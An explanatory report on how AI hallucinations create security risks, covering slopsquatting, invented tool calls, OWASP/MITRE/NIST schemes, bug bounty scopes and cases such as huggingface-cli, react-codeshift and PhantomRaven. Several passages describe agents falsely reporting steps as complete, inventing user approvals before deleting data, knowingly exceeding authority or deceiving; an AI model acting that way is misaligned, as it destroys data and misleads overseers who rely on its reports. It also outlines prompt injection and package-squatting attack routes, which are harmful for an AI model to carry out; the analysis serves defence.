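# Security risks from AI hallucination and how to detect them beyond penetration testing

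## Hallucination, security and four ways to check a system

A language model is a program that continues text, which lets it answer questions and write code. Some of its output is false but reads just like the rest, such as a made-up court ruling or software library. This is commonly called hallucination. A reader who notices the mistake loses a little time, but a person or program that acts on it can leak data or delete records, even though the system's code has no flaw and nobody has broken in.

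### How a model produces text

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random using those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process does not check whether the text is true.

Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how the model samples its next token. A token with score z has probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 2. The higher-scoring token is chosen 88% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%.

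If a model draws a different token early in an answer, the scores of all later tokens change, so the same request can lead to quite different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. A lower temperature would have produced one date more consistently, but that date could still be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that any detector that compares a model's answers with each other will miss a systematic error that the model repeats every time. In a working system, the input also varies, for example when another file is open or an instruction is reworded, so answers differ even at low temperature.

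### One request to install a library

An agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its output into actions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a script that reads PDF invoices. Other people have already published code for reading PDFs as packages, which are reusable software that programmers install by name. Public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, host these packages.

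The model generates an install command, including the package name, token by token. This command is a tool call, which is a request to run a program, query a service or change data. The software around the model runs the command, and the installer downloads the package with that name from the registry onto the machine. The developer usually sees only that the script works.

A model may invent a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. If the name is unregistered, the registry returns an error and the agent tries something else. But an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting, and supply malicious code under it. According to *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), once a coding agent installs the package, the attacker's code may run in the agent's own environment, and the consequences could include data theft and network access.

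Liu and colleagues also point out that package names are easy to check. PyPI holds more than 700,000 of them, but the list is finite and a name is either on it or not. Ground truth is an independent record like this one, against which a checker can judge an output true or false. Few of the facts that an agent relies on have such a clear record.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material it was given. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this confabulation and includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements. NIST also notes the criticism that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. The criticism is fair, but the word remains in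 common use. Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it only to answers given without sufficient knowledge, which are arbitrary or change between attempts. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

Liu and colleagues use the common distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material supplied to the model. An invented package name is a factuality error. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a faithfulness error. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the prompt. A tester needs an outside record to identify a factuality error, but can identify a faithfulness error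 by checking the output against the supplied file, log or instruction.

Both kinds also occur in tool calls, where they are harder to see because the falsehood may be in a parameter that no user reads. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory-data agent that was asked about quality problems at a bonding station. The agent had the right data and query templates, but it filled in an identifier that did not exist. The query returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no recorded failures. The paper also reports that across 72 tool calls without limits on the parameters, the model invented 43% of the identifier values. This was a small trial on one platform, so the percentage is weak evidence about other systems. The same kind of failure should still occur in them, because an empty result caused by a wrong identifier looks the same as one caused by an absence of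 failures.

The tool's name can also be false. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) sorts false calls into five classes: a tool that does not exist, an argument the tool does not accept, a value of the wrong type, a real tool that the agent is not allowed to use at that moment, and arguments that belong to a different tool. In the fourth class, the agent in effect invents a permission. In the fifth, the arguments sometimes fit the tool being called, and then no check of the call's form will detect the error.

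Iyer ran ten models on prompts written to provoke such calls. When the prompt only described the tools and the model wrote its call as free text, between 13% and 57% of attempts produced a hallucination, depending on the model. When the interface restricted the model to a fixed list of tools and arguments, calls to non-existent tools fell from 34 to 3, and all three came from the two weakest models. Iyer is a single independent researcher, and because the prompts were designed to provoke hallucinations, the percentages can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary traffic. The results do suggest that how an agent receives its list of tools matters a lot, perhaps more than the size of the model. In Iyer's tests, a model with 675 billion parameters did no better than one with about 8 billion.

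Finally, an agent can invent results. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers that follow a tool call, has one label for answers that contradict what the tool returned and another for answers that claim or offer an action no available tool can perform. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, also describes agents that report a step as complete without having carried it out. A false "backup finished" message is a faithfulness error, and the tool's log is enough to expose it.

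### Why it persists

Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Suppose every sentence in that text were true. The model would still make errors, because it has to spread probability over plausible sentences it has never seen, and some of those are false. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as invalid otherwise. Write V for the set of valid statements and E for the set of plausible false ones. Then

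error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is measured on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small. So statements that are hard to classify are also hard to generate correctly.

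Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn. For such facts, the lowest hallucination rate to expect is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Package names seem to have features of both. Their style is regular, so a model can easily produce a convincing name, but whether anyone has published a package under that name is close to an arbitrary fact. This is an inference from the theory, which Kalai and colleagues did not test on packages.

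Further training removes some of these errors, but the way developers score models hinders it by rewarding guesses. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which grades software patches by whether they pass tests. They propose announcing a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

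OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row below deducts one point per error.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead.

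The claim about scoring is less firmly established than the theorem, but it has some experimental support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, so a developer who wants a high accuracy ranking has a reason to leave the safeguard out. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) studies training and finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Neither result shows what share of the hallucinations in a finished product comes from scoring.

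Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise declined would never hallucinate. But it would be much less useful, so developers of coding agents have mostly chosen more useful systems that can hallucinate.

### What security means here

Security specialists usually divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read the data. An agent that posts a customer list to a public page breaches it. Integrity means that data and software change only in ways their owner has authorised. It is lost when an attacker's package rewrites part of a firm's code. Availability means that systems work when their users need them. If an agent falsely reports that the live orders table is a test copy and then deletes it, the shop cannot take orders.

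A security failure caused by hallucination is a loss of any of these that would not have happened if the model's output had been true. An exposure is a false output that could lead to such a loss but has not yet done so. Examples include an invented package name that nobody has registered and a phantom domain (a web domain invented by a model) that no attacker has used yet.

An attacker may benefit from a hallucination they did nothing to cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* stresses that these errors arise with benign inputs, and that an agent's later tool calls can amplify them. This makes hallucination a somewhat unusual problem for security teams, whose methods mostly assume an intruder.

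### Four ways to check a system

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to get past a system's security controls as an attacker would. It tests whether somebody can get in and, if so, how far.

Behavioural evaluation measures how often a system behaves in a defined way. The tester runs the model or agent many times on a fixed set of tasks and counts, for instance, how many of its install commands name a package that is not in the registry.

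In red-teaming, people or programs search without a fixed script for inputs that make the system fail, to learn what can go wrong and under which conditions. NIST says a red team can consist of specialists, ordinary users, people working with AI systems, or a mix of these, and warns that the quality of the findings depends on the team's background and expertise.

Monitoring means checking outputs, actions and outside signals while the system is in use, to find out whether the failure is happening on real requests. An outside signal might be someone registering a package name that the agent invented last month.

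### The running example

Suppose a firm has built a coding agent for its own developers and is deciding whether to release it. The agent will handle 5,000 requests a day. It can install packages from public registries, clone repositories (copy a whole project's code from a hosting site) and change a database. These actions depend on the model getting the package name, the repository address and the state of the data right. At this volume, a mistake made once in 1,000 requests will happen about five times a day, and the firm has to decide before release which of those mistakes would matter.

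## Deciding whether a false output is a security failure

The firm cannot investigate every mistake its coding agent makes in 5,000 requests a day. To pick out the ones that concern security, it can ask three questions about each:

1. Was the output false, or unsupported by the material the model had?
2. Did a person, program or agent rely on it?
3. Did confidentiality, integrity or availability suffer a loss that a true output would have avoided?

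If all three answers are yes, the firm has a security failure caused by hallucination. If the first two are yes and the third is "not yet", it has an exposure. A false output that nobody has acted on can also be an exposure if someone still could.

A tester should answer "not yet" rather than "no" only if they can name the event that must still happen before the false output becomes a security failure. Otherwise, every false output would count as an exposure. For an unregistered package name, that event is somebody registering it.

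You can answer the third question by replacing the false output with the true one, keeping everything else the same, and working out what would have happened next. Suppose the agent that mistook the live orders table for a test copy was clearing out test data. If it had correctly identified the table as live, it would have had no reason to delete it, so the hallucination caused the loss. But if the developer had ordered the deletion of that table whatever it contained, the orders would have been lost anyway. The hallucination doesn't have to be the only cause. Slopsquatting also needs an attacker, but it still counts because the correct package name would have kept the attacker's code out.

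### Applying the questions to hard cases

| Output | False or unsupported? | Relied on? | Avoidable loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in an essay | Yes | Perhaps | No | Ordinary error |
| Invented package name, unregistered | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Exposure |
| The same name after a harmless stranger registers it | Yes | Yes | Usually not yet | Usually an exposure |
| The same name after an attacker registers it | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the agent installs it | Security failure |
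| Invented user approval before a deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security failure |
| False "no vulnerabilities found" | Yes | Yes | Not until somebody exploits a flaw | Exposure at first |
| Insecure code that refers only to real things | No | Yes | Does not arise | Coding flaw |
| Attacker's agent reports credentials it never obtained | Yes | Yes, by the attacker | No | Setback for the attacker |

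Whether a false output is a security failure depends less on the type of fact than on what relies on it. A wrong date in an essay is harmless, but if a model misstates when a website's security certificate expires and an administrator renews it too late, browsers will warn visitors away and the site will be effectively unavailable.

In the three package cases, the model may produce exactly the same text each time while the registry, which the firm does not control, changes. An exposure can therefore become a failure overnight without any change to the agent, so a clean result in March is weak evidence that the same output is safe in June.

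The most awkward case in the table is the one where a harmless stranger has registered the name. A check that the package exists will pass, but the output is still false, because the model offered the package as a library for reading PDFs and it isn't one. PromptRiskDB, a public database of attacks on language models, describes a real example in which researchers uploaded an empty package under an invented name and tracked more than 30,000 downloads. An empty package does no damage, but its owner could replace it with malicious code at any time.

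Whether the firm has already lost integrity depends on what it authorised. If it keeps a list of approved packages, installing this one broke the rule and integrity is lost, even if the stranger meant no harm. If it lets the agent install anything from a public registry, the installation is still only an exposure, though one step closer to a failure.

The invented approval involves no outsider. It is a faithfulness error, which will show up in the log. The loss counts as caused by hallucination if the agent would have stopped or asked had it found that it had no approval.

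For a false "no vulnerabilities found", the answer to the third question is yes only if somebody exploited a flaw the scan should have reported and the firm would have fixed it in time had it known. The answer is usually no when the tool reports a flaw that doesn't exist. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The firm loses three hours of work but no data, so the answer is no. It would become yes if the engineer took a working service offline to repair the imaginary flaw.

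Insecure generated code is easy to misclassify as hallucination. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, discussed the two together in *LLM09*, an older entry on overreliance. But code can pass raw user input into a database query while using only real libraries and commands and making no false claim. If the model adds a comment that the query is safe against injection, the comment is false, and a developer who skips a review because of it has relied on a hallucination. The distinction matters little in practice, because a code scanner or a penetration test can find the flaw either way.

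In the last case, an intruder uses an agent to break into a network, and the agent wastes the intruder's time by reporting passwords that do not work. The victim may have suffered a serious breach, but accurate reporting would not have prevented any of it and might have made it worse.

### Other causes that leave the same trace

Three other kinds of failure can look just like hallucination from the outside. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies an instruction, for instance by hiding it in a web page the agent reads. In deception, the system internally represents the truth but outputs something else. An agent can also knowingly exceed its authority, meaning it represents the limits on its permissions but acts beyond them, perhaps without stating anything false.

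Slopsquatting differs from prompt injection, although both involve an attacker. Business Standard points out that squatting on invented names requires no malicious prompt and exploits no vulnerability in the model. The attacker only has to register an address that the model produces unaided. One incident can still involve both. If an agent clones a repository from an invented address and an attacker has put instructions in the files there, the hallucination leads the agent to the files and the prompt injection makes it follow the instructions. The answer to the third question is still yes, because the correct address would have avoided the loss.

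Suppose the firm's log shows the agent writing that the user has confirmed and then deleting records, but the user never confirmed anything. Several causes could produce the same message and deletion. The agent may have generated the confirmation because such exchanges usually include one. It may have read a document containing a planted line that says the user approves. The model may have represented the lack of approval and claimed otherwise, or it may have treated the confirmation as a formality and gone ahead without it.

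Injection is the easiest of these to check. With a complete record of everything the agent received, the tester can look for planted text, remove it and run the task again. Telling the others apart is much harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text comes from the same process as the answer and can also be false. The tester could vary the situation and see whether false approvals appear mainly when the agent needs only an approval to finish the task. That pattern would fit deception, but it would also fit hallucination, because training that rewards finished tasks could make "the user has confirmed" a likely continuation at that point. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a representation of the truth, but a firm that uses a model through an online service usually lacks that access.

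The first question concerns only whether the output was false, so some deceptive outputs will also count. Restricting "hallucination" to innocent error requires evidence beyond the output. For most decisions, the firm doesn't need to settle whether a false output was an error or deception. If the database accepts a deletion only when a separate system holds the user's approval, a claim of approval in the agent's text has no effect, whatever produced it. The cause matters more for prediction, because a rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker writes part of the input or when a system misreports only under particular conditions.

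### How the main schemes classify it

In its earlier Overreliance entry, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) attributed the problem to people and systems that trust output without checking it. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* shifted the emphasis to the output itself, calling misinformation a core vulnerability and hallucination one of its major causes. The 2026 edition, published in August, keeps the name but widens the scope. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, misinformation now covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

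Misinformation also rose from ninth place to seventh. For the first time, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners with a record of real incidents, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight. Invicti reports that the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap for any entry.

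This is decent evidence that practitioners underrate the problem, but it does not show how many of those incidents would pass the three questions. OWASP lists ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes of misinformation, and financial loss among its results, so the three wasted hours would qualify as misinformation. OWASP's entries also overlap. An agent that installs an attacker's package published under a name the model invented could fall under Misinformation, Supply Chain (fourth) or Excessive Agency (third), which covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous output. A firm that files each incident under only one entry will undercount the others.

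MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, classifies cases by what the attacker does. Its *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) announced two techniques involving hallucination for ATLAS, its catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. In *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, an attacker prompts models for packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names or email addresses and notes which of the results don't exist. In *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, the attacker creates one of those things and waits for a victim to interact with it. MITRE adds that different models have produced the same inventions, so an attacker who studies one model may catch users of another.

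These definitions are useful because they apply to much more than packages. But ATLAS lists attackers' techniques, so the invented approval doesn't fit naturally in it. A firm that used ATLAS as its only checklist would miss the hallucinations that do damage without an attacker.

NIST lists confabulation and information security as separate risks, which is reasonable because most confabulation has nothing to do with security. But a company may assign confabulation to its product quality team and information security to its security team, and slopsquatting, the registration of package names invented by AI models, belongs to both. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, treats confabulation as a security threat in its draft requirements for AI systems and includes slopsquatting.

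The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could. This resembles the distinction between a security failure and an exposure, but the OECD applies it to news events, while the three questions apply to single outputs. The monitor's entry *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* labels an entire practice, attackers registering web domains that models invent, as an incident. The stated reason, which the monitor marks as AI-generated, is that attackers had built and used phishing kits.

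That puts very different situations under one label. The underlying research came from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Business Standard reports that it found nearly 250,000 invented domains that anyone could still register. By the three questions, each of these is at most an exposure. Even if a domain hosts a phishing page, it meets the second question only if a person or agent went there because a model supplied the address. Someone who arrived from an email was a victim of ordinary phishing.

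### What the bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays outside researchers who report security flaws. Its scope rules show what a company is willing to treat as a vulnerability.

The main security programmes exclude hallucination. OpenAI excludes issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they also have a directly verifiable security impact on a service that its bounty covers. Its examples of excluded hallucinations include a model that pretends to reveal secrets and one that pretends to be a computer running code. The exclusion is sensible in those two cases because the model neither leaks a secret nor runs any code. It is harder to apply when a model invents a package name and an attacker publishes malicious code under that name. The install command then works, but the damage occurs on a customer's machine, and OpenAI's service could be working as designed.

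Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 covers only flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes hallucinations. It also excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker gains control of a package that other software relies on. This seems to cover slopsquatting, so a report about it could be rejected both as a hallucination and as dependency hijacking. In one mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run them. Under the policy, Anthropic holds the user who turns on this mode responsible and does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

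Google has judged false outputs by whether they could lead to harm. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded hallucinations in the researcher's own session and incorrect output with no feasible path to harming Google or its users. The rules accepted several kinds of attack if the model's output changed the state of a victim's account or data. Google started a separate programme for AI products in October 2025, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that it also excludes content issues such as hallucinations. According to SecurityWeek, the programme's highest standard reward, $20,000, is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

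A second OpenAI programme is the exception. Since March 2026 it has accepted reports about safety and abuse that do not meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, provided the report indicates "plausible and material harm". An agent that invents an approval and deletes a customer's files appears to fit, although the rules do not mention hallucination. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the programme targets design or implementation issues that lead to material harm, so a researcher would do better to report the missing safeguard than the false output.

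Reproducibility could be an obstacle. For prompt injection, OpenAI requires the behaviour to occur in at least 50% of attempts. It sets no figure for other harmful actions, but a similar standard would exclude a mistake that happens once in 1,000 requests, even though it would happen at the firm every day.

### Reliability fault or vulnerability?

The case for calling hallucination a reliability fault is stronger than security people sometimes admit. A vulnerability is normally a specific flaw that an engineer can find and permanently fix. OpenAI argues that model safety issues are not discrete bugs like this and often take substantial research to address. Anyone can also produce a false answer within minutes, so a company that paid for each one would soon have a huge queue of reports and very little to fix. The model's developer also cannot judge severity, because it depends on how the model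 is used. An invented package name is a nuisance in a chat window but a serious matter in an agent with permission to install software, and only the company that built the product knows which case applies. Finally, engineers already have good methods for faults that occur at some rate. They measure the rate, decide how much they can tolerate and design the rest of the system around it.

On the other side, an attacker can exploit this fault deliberately by looking for names that a model keeps inventing. A weakness can also be a security problem even if nobody can patch it. Security teams have spent decades dealing with employees who click on links in convincing emails, and they respond by limiting what one click can do. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, recommends a similar approach to AI in the announcement from OWASP (2026), which is to assume that it will sometimes fail or be fooled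 and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. Treating the fault as a security failure also has a practical advantage, because many companies give a vulnerability a severity score, an owner and a deadline, but only add a reliability fault to a long list of things to improve.

Considering the model and the system around it separately resolves much of the disagreement. The model's tendency to invent package names is a reliability fault, which its developer can reduce but probably not eliminate. Software that installs whatever it finds under an invented name has a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, because it runs code from an unverified source. The firm can fix this vulnerability by making the installer refuse any package that is not on an approved list, and a tester can confirm that it does.

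On this view, the bounty exclusions are mostly reasonable as rules about what a model developer will pay for, but they would be a poor guide to what the firm itself can ignore. If neither the developer, through its bounty, nor the registry takes responsibility for invented names, the risk stays with whoever connected the model to an installer.

Google's category of "abuse risk" may fit better than either label. Under Google's rules, such a risk is often inherent in a useful feature, and the company should protect the feature against exploitation at scale but need not remove it. Google applies the category to fake reviews and mass contact lookups, for example, and excludes hallucinations in a researcher's own session. Still, an agent that can install any package by name fits the description fairly well.

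### Disputes the questions leave open

Answering the three questions shows that a security failure does not require an attacker, that an unregistered name is not yet a breach, and that insecure code is not a hallucination merely because a model wrote it.

Deciding that a false output is a security failure does not establish how serious the exposure is or who is to blame. A package name that the agent invented once in a year of use gets the same label as one that it invents every morning, although the second is far more attractive to an attacker. If an attacker's package steals the firm's data, the model's developer, the firm, the registry and the attacker all contributed, and dividing responsibility among them is a matter for contracts and courts.

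The third question also depends on knowing what would have happened if the agent had been given the correct information. With complete logs and a repeatable task, the firm can rerun the agent with that information and see what it does. After a real incident, the firm often has neither and may only be able to say what would probably have happened.

Some outputs are not clearly true or false. Suppose the agent describes a database change as low risk, a developer approves it, and the shop goes down for an hour. A low-risk change can still go wrong, so the outage does not prove the description false. The firm could avoid this ambiguity by requiring statements it can check, such as whether the change deletes any rows, whether a backup exists and how long a test restore took.

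## Tracing how a false output leads to harm

A false output does no damage until a person or program acts on it. With the firm's coding agent, that could be the software that runs its tool calls, a developer who reads its answer, or a build server, which assembles the firm's product and installs every package the project lists. Tracing an output means following the false statement to the first step that changes something outside the model, such as running a program or deleting a row. The trace records who or what acted at that step, which permissions it had, and whether anything had checked the statement against ground truth.

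Suppose the agent invents a name for the PDF library. If it runs the install command itself, the trace has one step, which the agent's log records. If it instead writes the name into the project's list of required packages, the installation may happen later. A developer saves the file with the rest of the code, and the build server installs the package overnight, using permissions that may include the right to publish the firm's software. The agent's log will not show that installation, because the agent finished its work hours earlier.

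Harm can then occur in two ways. The first requires an attacker to register the invented name. In the second, the agent or a staff member causes the damage without any outsider being involved.

### Route one: an attacker registers the name

Researchers described this attack two years before it had a name. Nesbitt traces the name "slopsquatting" to a conversation in April 2025 with Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing how a registry's log of failed lookups would show which non-existent packages people were trying to install. Larson suggested the word, which combines "slop", a rude term for AI output, with "typosquatting". Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon, and by 12 April Willison (2025) had quoted the definition on his blog.

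The attack starts when a model invents a package name, often by blending two real ones. An attacker has to register the name before a victim's agent produces it, so only names that recur are worth registering. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested how often they recur in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024. He picked 20 questions that had already drawn an invented package and put each to four models 100 times. The repetition rate ranged from 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model. Across the wider study, 215 invented names came up in all four models.

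A example with made-up numbers shows why repetition matters. Suppose 1,000 of the firm's 5,000 daily requests install something, and one install in 100 names a package that does not exist, which makes ten a day. If all ten names are different and never recur, an attacker has almost no chance of guessing them in advance. But if one name accounts for two of the ten, whoever registers it can expect about two installs a day from this firm, plus more from other firms that use the same model.

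Nesbitt points out that attackers can get recurring names from published studies as well as by prompting models, and that a registry's log of failed lookups would be even more useful to them. He has heard people call those logs "toxic waste".

An attacker can usually register an invented package name easily. Registration on PyPI and npm is free, and the first person to ask for an unused name generally gets it. However, Lanyado found that many invented names for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, began with a prefix its registry reserves for a particular company, so an outsider could not have claimed them. The Go language has no central registry and uses web addresses as package names. Many of the invented addresses pointed to an account or domain that somebody already owned, so an attacker could not have claimed those either. A firm that counts every invented name as an exposure will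 therefore overstate its risk in .NET and Go.

Then the attacker waits for an install. npm automatically runs certain scripts that come with a package, as Koi Security explains, so the attacker's code can run before anybody has opened the package. It runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation. On a developer's laptop, those permissions may give access to cloud passwords and private code, and on a build server they may give access to the keys for releasing software. npx, an npm command that downloads a package and runs it at once, asks for confirmation first, but most people and any agent with permission to confirm will probably do so.

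Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, stops working once an attacker registers the name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One of them, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDFs, belongs to an unrelated text formatter last released in 2012. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a classifier that flagged 179 package names suggested by coding models running on local machines, and about half of those names were already on PyPI. The flagged names included a few ordinary projects with thin records, one of them Mozilla's, so the share on PyPI does not measure how many were attacks, but it does suggest that an existence check would pass a large share of suspicious names.

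### Two older attacks on package names

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a slight misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for somebody to type it. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, gives the example of a 2017 npm package whose name differed from a popular one only by a missing hyphen. npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones. This does little against names invented by AI, because most of them do not closely resemble that of any single package. In the largest study of these invented names, which Durnas cites, only 13% looked like misspellings and about half were pure fabrications.

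In dependency confusion, the package name is correct but the installer fetches the package from the wrong place. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and set their installers to search the public one as well. If an attacker publishes a public package with the same name and a very high version number, some installers will choose it over the internal one. Nesbitt recounts how the researcher Alex Birsan used this method to run his code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in bug bounties. Birsan, who published his findings in February 2021, first had to find the internal names in leaked files and error messages, one company at a time.

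| | Typosquatting | Dependency confusion | Slopsquatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the mistake | A person mistypes | The installer picks the public copy | A model invents a name |
| How the attacker finds names | Misspells popular packages | Searches for leaked internal names | Prompts models or reads published lists |
| Was the requested name right? | No | Yes | No |
| Does blocking similar names help? | Often | No | Rarely |

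Nesbitt suggests that the last two could combine. A model trained on leaked code might suggest a company's internal package name, and an attacker who had registered that name publicly would then reach developers at the one company that uses it. He calls this speculative and knows of no case. The company can easily guard against it by configuring its package installers to fetch internal names only from the private registry.

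### Repositories, domains and agent skills

The same route exists wherever anyone can cheaply claim an unused name and software will fetch whatever it finds there.

A repository address on a hosting site such as GitHub has two parts, the account and the project. If the agent invents only the project, only the account's owner can create it, but if the agent invents the account too, anyone can open that account and fill the project with code. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have already run code through popular AI assistants by squatting on invented names.

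An attacker can register a domain that a model has invented for a few dollars a year. An agent that visits the site may then read the attacker's instructions, or it may mistake the site for a real online service and send it a password. Unit 42 counted many invented domains that were still available to register.

An agent skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and it can include commands. If a model writes the skill and invents a package name in it, every agent that loads the file receives the same name. An attacker can therefore exploit a single mistake in a widely copied file, without needing models to repeat it. Switching to a model that invents fewer names would not protect a firm from invented names already in the skills it loads.

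People also refer to packages that don't exist. In July 2025, Eriksen followed a database library's documentation and found an instruction to run a package that nobody had published (*npx Confusion*). Checks on package names should therefore cover every name, whether it came from a model, a manual or a colleague.

### Field cases on route one

Lanyado uploaded the empty test package mentioned in the previous section. He had noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist, so he claimed the name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does offer a command of that name, but users get it by installing a different package. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. He reports that huggingface-cli received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Installation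 instructions published by Alibaba included it, according to a March 2024 article from The Register reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

The experiment showed that an outsider can register a package under a name that models invent and get it installed on many machines. It is much weaker evidence of how many of those installs models caused. Someone who knew the command could easily have guessed that the package had the same name, and one build server can download a package hundreds of times. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says their cause is unclear.

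**react-codeshift.** This case is more firmly linked to a model. On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido claimed the npm package name react-codeshift, which nobody had published before. The name blends jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting code. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to a single change to a GitHub repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run the invented package. By the time Eriksen claimed the name, 237 repositories contained it. Most were direct copies of the original, but one user had added it to more than 30 of their own projects, and somebody had translated the instructions into Japanese.

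Eriksen then tracked the package's downloads. A newly claimed name usually draws 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and sites that mirror the registry, and none afterwards. react-codeshift had about 74 on the first day and then between one and four on each of the next five. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. This is the most likely explanation, but download figures do not show who made a request, so some could have come from curious developers. Eriksen says there were no victims, but anyone could have claimed the name during the previous three months, and whoever did would have been running code on a few machines a day.

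**PhantomRaven.** In October 2025 Koi Security described 126 npm packages, published since August and downloaded more than 86,000 times in total. Each contained a harmless script that printed a greeting, but also listed a dependency at a web address outside npm. The installer therefore fetched a second package from the package author's server and ran a hostile-looking script in it. npm's website showed no dependencies, and scanners that examined only the published files missed the fetched code. Whoever controlled the server could change that code at any time, or send different code to different victims.

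Koi says the names exploit hallucination. Its evidence is that they look plausible, for example because they match a real package's name without its technical prefix, and that a model might suggest them. Koi shows no test in which a model did. A person could also come up with many of these names, because ESLint, the code checker that several of the packages imitate, lets developers omit the prefix in their settings files. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, describe 88 later packages from the same author. They also call the strategy slopsquatting, but they say one group of names relies on developers forgetting to type a prefix.

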